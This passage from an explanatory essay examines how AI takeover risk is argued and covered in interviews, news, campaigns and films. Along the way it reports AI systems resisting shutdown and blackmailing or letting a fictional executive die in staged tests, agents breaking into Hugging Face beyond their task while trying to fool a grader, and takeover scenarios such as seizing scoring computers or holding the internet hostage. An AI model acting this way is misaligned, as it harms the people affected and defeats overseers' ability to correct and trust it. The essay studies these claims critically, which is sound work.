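The gap in the second row matters most, because that premise explains why a machine that understands people would still act against their wishes. Hinton said that some defence departments would not want AI to be nice to everyone, but that is a worry about AI's owners. Viewers also did not hear about any experiment in which an AI had sought control. Nor did they learn that some experts think the takeover argument is wrong, since the only critics Bennett mentioned call it a distraction. He also never asked whether people could just switch the machine off.

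### Why an AI would want control

In October 2023, Hinton told Scott Pelley of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that machines might take over. "I'm not saying it will happen," he added (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). He said it would be great if people could stop machines from ever wanting to take over, but it wasn't clear that they could. The broadcast didn't include the airport example or mention subgoals, so its audience learned less than PBS viewers had about why machines might want control.

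Viewers of Hinton's 60 Minutes interview heard a lot about consciousness. He told Pelley that AI systems have experiences "in the same sense as people do", that they probably weren't conscious yet, and that they would be in time. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, pointed out that the first two claims seem to contradict each other. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports that Hinton now thinks existing systems may already be conscious, which many researchers dispute. He was wiser to leave the subject out of his PBS interview, because the takeover argument doesn't depend on it and people who find talk of machine consciousness absurd may dismiss the argument as well.

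Hinton uses the journey example again in One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop*, where an AI that has to get from Britain to North America works out that it must first get to an airport. By September 2026, according to Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, he had told The Atlantic that a moderately intelligent AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might decide to eliminate people. A more intelligent one might understand that the point was to make the world better for people. Hinton worried that this understanding would not help unless the AI also cared about making the world better for people, and he said that present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they have been given. This partly fills the gap in the PBS interview.

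Russell now often gives a different reason why AI would seek power. He told an audience in Delhi in November 2026 that developers produce "imitation humans" by training models on what people have written, so the models will probably want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, as those people do, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. In his older example, a robot resists being switched off because it could not fetch the coffee if it were off. If models copy a wish for power from text, developers could try changing the text or training the wish away, but if the wish follows from having a goal, as in the coffee example, it could come back with the next goal. Russell also does not explain why models would copy people's ambition but not their restraint, when the same text is full of people who keep promises and accept being overruled.

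Yudkowsky and Soares say the AI's motive would come from odd goals that training leaves behind, and they stress that it need not dislike anyone. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", makes a similar point but does not draw their conclusion. He told Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, that the models behind that summer's break-ins were amoral, not evil, and "didn't know they're cheating". He was probably right about the lack of malice, but many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had written that the attack was outside their task, so ignorance does not explain what they did.

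### Why people could not simply switch it off

When Pelley suggested turning a malevolent AI off, Hinton said that it would persuade people not to, having learned how to manipulate them from every novel and all of Machiavelli. Marcus disagreed with Hinton about almost everything to do with the systems' intelligence, but thought he was "totally right about this". In his view, a program could manipulate people by repeating the right bits of text without understanding them. So people who doubt that these systems are intelligent can still accept this part of Hinton's argument.

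Russell's answer relies instead on people's dependence on the internet. In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, he imagines that AI systems shut down American air traffic control for several weeks. The public loses patience and the government tries to take the AI systems offline, but they take over the internet. People could still shut down the internet, but the harm would be too great because supply chains would collapse, causing tens of trillions of dollars in losses and perhaps millions of deaths.

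Russell's story is easier to examine than Hinton's answer, because engineers can study how long hospitals, ports or banks could run without the internet and prepare them for an outage. But the story depends on the AI being able to take over the internet, and Russell did not say how the AI would do that or how he arrived at the costs.

Both answers also assume that people know they need to switch the AI off. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents didn't persuade anyone or hold anything to ransom. The company could shut them down once it understood what they were doing, but by then the attack had been over for a week. A host might get a more useful answer by asking how anyone would know when to switch the AI off.

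### How it would happen

On the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton how AI could kill everyone, after he had agreed that a 10% chance of this was not unreasonable. He said there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating. "Actually I do want to know that," she replied, and asked for one example. The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) reports that he said an AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, design biological and computer viruses, or launch devastating cyberattacks. In November he told Channel 4 News that it might create viruses like the one behind COVID-19 or gain access to the systems that control nuclear weapons, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*.

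These lists of weapons leave out how an AI would get a virus made, who would help it and why nobody would notice, which are the parts sceptics doubt.

Russell has argued that people may be unable to understand how a superintelligent AI might take control. He told NDTV in September that chimpanzees could not describe how humans might wipe them out, because they cannot understand nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about chess players who face a stronger opponent. In his 2023 TED talk, he said he did not expect "marching robot armies with glowing red eyes", because something really intelligent would choose a method that gave people no chance to fight back.

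The chess comparison is reasonable in that people cannot predict the moves of a much better player, but chess players start with equal pieces, while an AI starts with whatever access people have given it. The chimpanzee comparison makes the claim very hard to challenge, because if people are like chimpanzees next to an AI, their failure to see how a takeover would work is no evidence against one. In Christiano's scenario, a system first seizes the computers that calculate its score and then needs more and more control to protect them. This scenario is more useful to a doubter because each step could turn out to be wrong.

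Russell also described gradual loss of control to NDTV viewers. An office worker teaches an AI to do his job, the same happens at every level of the company, and eventually the AI runs it. As people do less mental work, they become less able to take that work back. Viewers can compare this scenario with their own workplaces. It probably gets less attention because it has no moment of attack.

### What people should do

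Hinton's advice has changed. He told PBS that stopping AI development would be "a big mistake" because AI is useful in medicine and elsewhere, and he asked for more money and more scientists to work on controlling it. He told *60 Minutes* that he saw no path that guaranteed safety, and that governments should regulate AI and ban military robots by treaty. He has since called for a ban on developing superintelligence, although BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he also considers more powerful AI inevitable. In his 2026 interview with The Atlantic, he said he wanted an independent body to test advanced systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

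Russell objects to talk of slowing down. He told NDTV that driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60 does not help much. He wants companies to be required to show that their systems are safe before they proceed, as aircraft makers must. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could show that at present. In his TED talk he called for an international ban on large training runs, with countries tracking the sale of AI chips and being willing to risk war to destroy an unmonitored data centre. Marcus's proposals included a law requiring machines to disclose that they are machines.

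The comparison with medicines and aircraft fits the takeover argument badly, though it makes regulation sound familiar. Unlike a drug, a capable AI might behave differently because it is being tested, and then passing the test would prove little. Russell's wording partly avoids this problem, because he asks companies to demonstrate safety and does not say that a test would be enough. Nobody has yet worked out what such a demonstration would consist of, and hosts rarely ask, perhaps because the question about remedies usually comes last.

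### Children, tigers, chickens and aliens

Speakers use analogies because few listeners can picture a superintelligence. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested whether such descriptions affect how people judge an AI. They told 260 people that an AI assistant was like, for instance, a toddler or an experienced butler. The assistant was played by a hidden person who did not know which description each participant had read. Participants rated it more highly when the description had suggested low competence, although it performed equally well.

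The effect of metaphors on political opinions is less certain. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky found in 2011 that people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus". Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in a 2014 follow-up. These experiments are a reason to examine Hinton's analogies, but they don't measure how persuasive his analogies are because none of them used those analogies.

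The example of a two-year-old illustrates how someone can be manipulated without force. But a parent usually wants what is good for the child, and a child, unlike an adult dealing with an AI, has no colleagues to consult or records to check. The comparison also assumes that an AI will be as far ahead of adults as adults are of toddlers, which is disputed.

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that "the best way to understand it emotionally" was to think of someone with a cute tiger cub, who should worry unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the remark, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton repeated the comparison to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. The analogy is a good warning against relying on the good behaviour of weak systems. However, people know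 what cubs become because they have seen grown tigers, and nobody has seen a superintelligence. LeCun's main complaint is that people wrongly attribute evolved drives to machines, and the analogy encourages this because tigers evolved to kill.

Hinton has also said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. In *The end of humanity*, Russell makes the same point to Danny Fortson with gorillas, whose future depends on what humans allow. Both comparisons convey a loss of power better than the tiger does. But neither chickens nor gorillas designed humans or decided how to train them. Humans also keep billions of chickens for food, whereas Hinton told Zhao (2025) that a superintelligent AI "may not need us at all".

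A comparison with ants fits that worry better. Hawking wrote in 2015 that someone building a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants, but will still flood an anthill that is in the way. The example is memorable and explains how an AI could do great harm without hatred. But it assumes that the AI would care as little about people as engineers care about ants. It doesn't show whether training would produce such indifference, which is a question for the argument's second premise.

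Near the end of the PBS interview, Hinton said that it was as if aliens had landed and people hadn't taken it in "because they speak good English". The comparison is a useful reminder that a chatbot can sound human but work very differently from a person. In November 2026 he used it to alarm people, saying that companies were creating alien beings with whom people would not want to share the planet. But companies build AI and decide when to release it, whereas aliens would arrive on their own. Bender and Gebru's complaint about talk of powerful digital minds applies here, because the comparison draws attention away from those companies. The comparison also conflicts with Russell's phrase "imitation humans", and a listener who hears both men could reasonably ask whether AI is dangerous because it resembles people or because it differs from them.

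Unlike the other comparisons, Hinton offers the mother and baby as a solution. He often asks for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one, as in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. His own example is a baby, whose mother cares about it so much that it gets its way. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it cares more about people than about itself. He admitted in Toronto that this was the best he could do so far, and nobody knows how to give AI these instincts reliably.

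Even if AI systems could be made motherly, people might not like the result. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but she decides where it lives and what it eats, and it cannot overrule her. By Christiano's definition, a world run by motherly AI systems might still count as a takeover, though a kind one. According to one of Hinton's slides, the AI would want people to realise "their full but rather limited potential". This arrangement may be acceptable to someone who mainly fears extinction but not to someone who cares about self-government. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, but the proposal includes no way for people to do the same.

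### Two of Russell's claims on NDTV

In November 2026 Russell told NDTV that observation and some measurement show that AI systems have "a very strong self-preservation instinct". He added that they believe their own existence is more important than that of human beings. In Delhi he based the claim about self-preservation on staged tests in which models used blackmail to avoid being switched off.

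Many models have acted to avoid shutdown in staged tests, often to finish a task. Calling this an "instinct" is less accurate, because the word suggests a fixed drive that appears everywhere, and the test results depended heavily on the instructions and the situation. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents even risked their own runs to help others.

The best evidence for the second claim comes from a more extreme version of Anthropic's blackmail study. In the scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most models cancelled the emergency call that would have saved him, at least in some runs. The researchers called this set-up extremely contrived. The result is alarming because it shows that models can choose an action that would kill someone, but it does not show that they hold a general belief about the value of human lives.

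Russell also suggested machines that knew more physics might "turn off the sun for a few days" so that its radiation missed the Earth. He said the planet would become a frozen ball of nitrogen and oxygen, and everyone would probably be dead within 72 hours.

A rough calculation shows that the timing is wrong. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre on average and radiates about the same amount into space. Without sunlight, each square metre would lose about 21 million joules a day. Cooling the column of air above it by 1°C removes about 10 million joules, so the air would cool by roughly 2°C a day, or 6°C in 72 hours. Places far from the sea would cool faster, but heat stored in the oceans would slow cooling elsewhere. A few dark days would damage crops and cause panic, but they would not kill everyone or freeze the atmosphere, because nitrogen freezes at −210°C.

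Blocking the light would also be an enormous project. A shade could sit about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where the gravity of the Sun and the Earth would help to keep it between them. It would have to be about 26,500 kilometres wide, roughly twice the width of the Earth, to put the whole planet in full shadow. Even at one gram per square metre, it would have a mass of about 550 million tonnes. Stopping the nuclear reactions inside the Sun would not be a faster way to darken the Earth, because their energy takes many thousands of years to reach the Sun's surface.

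Russell could reply that he was illustrating something people might not understand, and that a superintelligence might know physics that makes these figures irrelevant. Nobody can rule that out, but then the example adds nothing to the general claim that a superintelligence might do surprising things, and the figure of 72 hours makes the example sound like a calculated result.

### Whether vivid examples help

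Derbyshire had good reason to insist on an example. A viewer can ask a biologist about a claim involving engineered viruses, but has no way to check a statement as vague as "It could get rid of us." People also tend to underestimate a danger when they think of it only in general terms. In a 1994 paper, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people gave a higher total for the share of Americans who die of natural causes, and one closer to the truth, when the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. Someone who cannot think of any way for an AI to cause a catastrophe may similarly rate the risk too low.

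Detail can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an event seem too likely. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how likely it was that a flood in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. Another group, asked about an earthquake in California causing such a flood, gave a higher estimate on average. The second event cannot be more likely, because any such flood in California is also a flood in North America. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to happen exactly as told. An interviewee who describes a hacked laboratory releasing an engineered virus may therefore make viewers more afraid of that event than the evidence justifies.

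A bad example can also discredit a sound argument. *60 Minutes* illustrated the power of AI with a moving story that Google's chatbot Bard wrote from six words about unworn baby shoes. The story left Pelley almost speechless. Marcus pointed out that the six words are themselves a famous very short story, often attributed to Hemingway, with millions of mentions online. Bard did add its own plot, but Pelley had presented the result as an astonishing invention when it began with familiar material. Viewers who learn that the six words were already famous, or that the atmosphere would not freeze, may stop trusting the speaker on subjects where he is right.

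Some critics object to frightening people. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained of "fear-mongering" when she shared a stage with Hinton in August 2026, though she thought utopian talk was no more helpful. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chip company that earns most of its money from AI, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong and that spreading fear did society no good, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika. Hinton answered that he was describing a serious possibility, not predicting a particular event. He has made at least one bad prediction, however. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, and Marcus noted seven years later that AI had replaced none.

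Hosts can also explain the technology before discussing the danger, though a ten-minute news interview rarely has time for this. In WBUR's *The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong* (2025), Meghna Chakrabarti told her radio listeners that she had done "something a little wicked" by teasing them with the end of humanity. She then had Hinton explain how neural networks learn before they discussed the danger, so that listeners could judge his predictions with some knowledge of the technology.

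An example that explains a mechanism usually holds up better when checked than one that describes the end of the world. The trip to the airport is a dull example, but it shows why a system might seek something nobody asked for, and it contains no claim that a physicist could refute. Since July 2026 speakers have also had a real incident to cite. Hinton told Channel 4 News that the break-in at Hugging Face was like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and that AI's Chernobyl was still to come. The comparison makes clear that the incident was serious but not catastrophic, although Hinton presented a future catastrophe as certain.

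Real cases can also become exaggerated. According to Mint's account of the Atlantic interview, Hinton said the agents had tried to mislead researchers about what they were doing. The investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an imaginary grader. The accurate version is harder to present on television because it is stranger and takes longer to explain.

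## How news coverage, campaigns and films present it

Hinton chose which danger to talk about on PBS. Newspaper editors make the same choice with every article, and researchers have counted articles to see which dangers they choose.

### What the counts show

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined the text of 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries in six regions, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that reported some harm and sorted the harms into categories. An article that reported several harms could count in several rows of the table.

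| Harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, such as lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Violations of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Legal and rights-related harms, including privacy, discrimination and copyright, appeared in 32.9% of the articles. Almost twice as many articles covered discrimination as existential risk, and more than three times as many covered economic harm as existential risk. This suggests that takeover stories had not crowded out coverage of other harms, at least until late 2024.

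The percentages are rough. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own for 1,060 harms and found that about 15% of GPT-4o's were plainly wrong. The existential category also includes wars started by AI, while a worry about losing control of the financial system was counted as economic harm. The sample excludes Latin America, paywalled sites and anything not in English. Errors of this size probably don't explain a three-to-one gap, but they make differences of one or two percentage points meaningless.

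Existential risk appeared most often in Europe and the Middle East, at 9% of articles, and least often in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which used a different list of risks, also found that coverage varied by country for every category except privacy and security.

Existential risk may well have a larger share of readers' attention than of published articles. A Guardian writer said in 2023 that his piece on the worst AI could do had drawn five times as many readers as its counterpart on the best, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. If every article on existential risk drew five times as many readers as each other article, the 7.2% of articles on the subject would get about 28% of the reading, though one pair of articles can't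 establish such a ratio.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied which ideas people use to make sense of AI. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter users up to April 2023, and conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI. They used software to find groups of words with related uses. In the newspapers, the group they labelled "bias" included terms from law and social life, such as "discrimination", "racial" and "stereotypes". On Twitter, the group they labelled "existential risk" included terms that would fit an action film, such as "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out".

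In the interviews, people in the industry disagreed about who was responsible for biased systems. Some said developers and others said nobody in particular, but the most common answer was that the data were at fault. Bender and Gebru object to this kind of answer because somebody chose the data.

In 2017, years before ChatGPT, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with growing hope for its use in health care. None of these studies covers 2026, when the warnings multiplied.

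### September to November 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic, and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to CBS News, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, an Associated Press explainer (Veiga, 2026), instead attributes a 10% estimate to Coxon. Both men may have given an estimate, but they worked at the same company and presumably saw much of the same evidence, so their figures are probably not independent.

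Four days later Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow down. Veiga published the explainer two days after that. It distinguishes AI that escapes control from AI that criminals or governments misuse, and notes that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the summer's incidents. Veiga answers "No one knows" to the question of how reasonable the fears are, which is more careful than much of the coverage that critics complain about. However, neither the AP explainer nor the CBS one mentions discrimination. The omission is defensible because both explain a particular warning, but someone who learned about AI's dangers only from these two articles would not know that anyone had lost a job because of biased software.

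Christiano gave his lectures from 9 to 11 November, and news outlets reported different time frames for the risk he described. BetaKit quotes him as seeing "material risk" of a takeover within six to 18 months, while Infobae gives six to 12. On 11 November Hinton told an interviewer that the possibility Christiano described was terrifying and that he would pass the message on to government leaders that Friday. La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) ran a separate story on Hinton's reaction. Hinton's support shows that he takes Christiano seriously, but it added no new evidence.

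On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of AI that improves itself. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected reactions. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence, which he and Representative Greg Casar had already proposed in a bill. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that no superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology.

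EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) compares the positions of three company heads who were arguing with one another. Altman said on 18 November that people should not willingly let AI decide humanity's direction, however capable it becomes. Wang worried that people might lose the ability to steer AI even if they wanted to stay in control. On 25 November Amodei denied that Anthropic favoured giving AI political authority, which he distinguished from letting it do limited jobs independently, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs.

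Altman, Wang and Amodei all say that people should stay in charge, so a headline about a clash would exaggerate, but they have different dangers in mind. Altman's warning concerns a choice and fits a gradual loss of control, while Wang's fits a sudden loss that leaves people no choice. Amodei's distinction is sensible for any single system, but it doesn't answer Kulveit's argument that people could lose control even if AI systems only do limited jobs. The hospital's purchasing agent, for example, only bought gloves and never had political authority, yet after ten years nobody could do without it.

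### Two headlines and their sources

El Diario de Sonora, a Mexican news site, reported on Christiano's first lecture under a headline that translates as "OpenAI board member warns that an AI accident could be deadly in the near future". Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, but *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) states that he was speaking only for himself. A reader of the headline could easily mistake the warning for an admission by OpenAI.

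In other respects the headline is milder than the lecture, since Christiano was talking about the end of human control, not just a deadly accident. The article itself distorts his estimate of the risk. It reports that the risk remains "exceptionally high" even with effective policies, and in the next sentence that Christiano compared it to a coin toss. He said both things, but the article omits the condition he attached to the coin toss, so readers will take 50% as his forecast, although he expected the real risk to be much lower.

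Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, made a video about an Anthropic test in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. Few people watched it at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

The new title was based on the study's extreme version, in which models cancelled an executive's emergency call. The executive was fictional, so nobody died. The new title also replaced a description of the main finding with one of a side experiment that its designers had warned readers not to take at face value. The change may not account for all 10 million views, but creators who see a result like that will probably try it again.

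### The probabilities the press quotes

Reporters often sum up the danger in a single percentage. The best-known figures answer different questions.

| Source | Figure | Event | Period | Condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | 30 years | None reported | Personal judgement |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI "could kill all humans" | 10 years | None reported | Personal judgement |
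| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% and 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | One year and three years | None reported | Personal judgement |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "Coin flip" | AI takeover, which some or all people might survive | None reported | Companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Personal judgement |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 5% or 10% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 100 years in one version, otherwise none | None | Median answer of AI researchers |

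AI Impacts, a research group, asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Different respondents saw different versions of the question. The median answer was 5%, but it rose to 10% when the question named people's inability to control AI as the cause. These answers are inconsistent, because an outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined. Naming an earthquake as the cause of a flood also raised people's estimates in an earlier study. In the version limited to 100 years, the median was 5% but the mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers. A journalist could report 5%, 10% or 14.4% as the expert estimate from this one survey.

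The five rows average 19%, taking 15% for Hinton, 10% for Hubinger, 15% and 50% for Christiano and 5% for the survey. This average is meaningless, if only because the estimates cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, Hinton's 10–20% over 30 years would be between 3.5% and 7% over ten, and Hubinger's 10% over ten years would be above that whole range.

The figures also refer to different events. Suppose one expert gives takeover a 20% chance and thinks half of all takeovers would kill everyone, while another gives a 10% chance that a takeover will kill everyone. The two may agree completely, but averaging their figures gives 15%, as if both were estimates of the same event.

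Christiano's 50% estimate applies only if companies build AI as fast as they can, so comparing it with the other estimates requires knowing how likely that is. If the chance of such a race is 20%, and the risk is 10% without one, the overall risk is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. If the chance of a race is 60%, the overall risk is 34%. thezvi quotes Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That estimate covers only what AI could do, not whether it would try.

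Christiano's September figures, which Infobae takes from the technology site Gizmodo, can at least be compared with each other. A 4% risk in the first year and 15% over three years imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. Together, they show that he thought the danger was growing.

The Philadelphia Inquirer says that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. That may be true, but many experts evidently think the danger is real without thinking it is imminent. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

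### Statements, paid videos and a film

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Altman and Amodei. The statement gives no date, probability or proposal, and leaves open whether the danger comes from AI that escapes control or from people who misuse it. These omissions help explain how people who disagreed about much else could sign it.

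The statement also left much for the press to interpret. Morris (2026), in *VET*, argues that some signatories meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, and that headlines made extinction sound near. Her example is a New York Times report by Kevin Roose headlined "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". Like the statement, the headline gives no date, so it is a poor example of her point. It does turn a call to reduce a risk into an announcement that the risk exists, but the signatories already assumed that it does. Politicians repeated the statement too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a speech to the European Parliament that September (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

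The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 goes much further than the 2023 statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton signed it, but Altman and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, were not among the signatories when it came out. A company can agree that preventing extinction should be a priority without changing what it does, but this ban would stop its main project.

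More recent campaigns try to reach people who wouldn't read a petition. The videos that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, posted on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total. A single video that it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million. One of the paid videos is titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley supports creators who agree to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which can include jobs as well as catastrophe.

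Views measure a campaign's reach but not whether it convinced anyone. Even the presenter of a sponsored video may not agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode for ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other views seriously.

*The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, brings the argument to cinemas. Roher, who is about to become a father, asks people who fear AI, people who welcome it and the heads of AI companies what kind of world his child will live in. The film's subtitle, *Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, suggests that he ends up somewhere between fear and optimism. Its trailer features Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, the group that tested whether models would resist shutdown. The trailer has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, though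 the film's audience may be much smaller.

### Who pays, on both sides

Much of the money behind the warnings comes from a few people who became rich through technology. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early engineer at Skype, are the most influential donors. Over the past decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, grants and organisations that urged governments and universities to take existential risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Freethink complains that journalists quote these organisations without saying who funds them. It advises journalists to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who paid for it.

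The advice is good, and it applies equally to people who play down the danger. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with President Trump support super PACs, American campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. These groups call the other side "doomers" and accuse it of holding America back. One of the largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has since started his own super PAC and blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Anthropic has funded the opposite side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI rules.

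Some of the industry's criticism is about violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the language of "doomers". An online account in the suspect's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One reader's crime doesn't show that a book's argument is wrong, but people who tell millions of viewers that everyone may soon die have reason to say clearly which responses they reject.

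Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit focused on AI fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides has polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace "AI safety" or resist it, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. On her account, the dispute over AI takeover can harm efforts to protect civil rights even when neither side opposes them.

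### Do companies gain from the warnings?

A company that warns its product could end the world also advertises how powerful the product is. It may also gain from regulation if only large companies can afford to follow the rules. The super PACs make this accusation against Anthropic, which received early investment from Moskovitz and Tallinn.

Some evidence is consistent with this. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares uses the term "closed loop" for successive generations of its models speeding one another up. Such a loop is the danger Christiano describes, but it also gives investors a reason to buy the shares. Wang's post did not commit Meta to anything. If every company slowed down, as Amodei has urged, Anthropic would lose less than if it slowed down alone, because its competitors would not overtake it.

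But the charge does not fit many of the people who give the warnings. Coxon gave his as he left Anthropic, Hinton had already left Google, and Russell is a university professor. Many of them ask for a ban, which would destroy the business that the warnings supposedly promote. OpenAI and Meta also back groups that campaign against both the people giving the warnings and the rules they want, so the industry does not act as if fear helps it. At most, some companies gain from some warnings, especially vague ones.

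According to Infobae, Gizmodo noted that some safety nonprofits also have an interest in urgency because it helps them raise money, but thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Kokotajlo, by contrast, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement may be "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt those companies.

Motives are a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but they can't show that it is false. Companies that sell smoke alarms benefit from warnings about fires, but the danger of fire is real.

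### Human-like language and science fiction

Another criticism concerns the words used to describe AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why people treat AI as if it had a human mind. Grammar is part of the reason. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb makes the program sound like a speaker who means something. Fluent language strengthens the impression because until recently only people could produce it. Decades of science fiction have also given people a ready-made picture of AI as a character.

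Bareis and colleagues found the same habit among academics. Many of the 81 peer-reviewed papers they read on AI and existential risk compare AI with a human rival or tie the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives when it becomes aware of its own mortality. They also criticise arguments that shift unnoticed from "if AI could do this" to "when AI does this", and they want more attention to the companies, infrastructure and politics that any such future would depend on.

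This is a fair criticism of those papers, since the takeover argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious or fearing death. It is weaker evidence about the argument's strongest versions, because Bareis and colleagues searched only two databases of academic journals, and Christiano, Yudkowsky and most others who developed the argument published it in books, blogs and reports. The review does show that journalists can't avoid the problem just by quoting a professor.

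Freethink advises reporters not to say that AI "wants" something or even that it "behaves" in some way. The advice against "behaves" goes too far, since engineers speak of how a bridge behaves in high wind without implying that it has feelings. Reporters would also struggle to describe what happened at Hugging Face without verbs like "search", "copy" and "attack". Freire and colleagues argue more moderately that describing a system in terms of goals can be useful but doesn't by itself show that the system has intentions or understanding. A reporter could write that an agent "ran commands on another company's servers" rather than that it "wanted to escape", which is more accurate and no less alarming.

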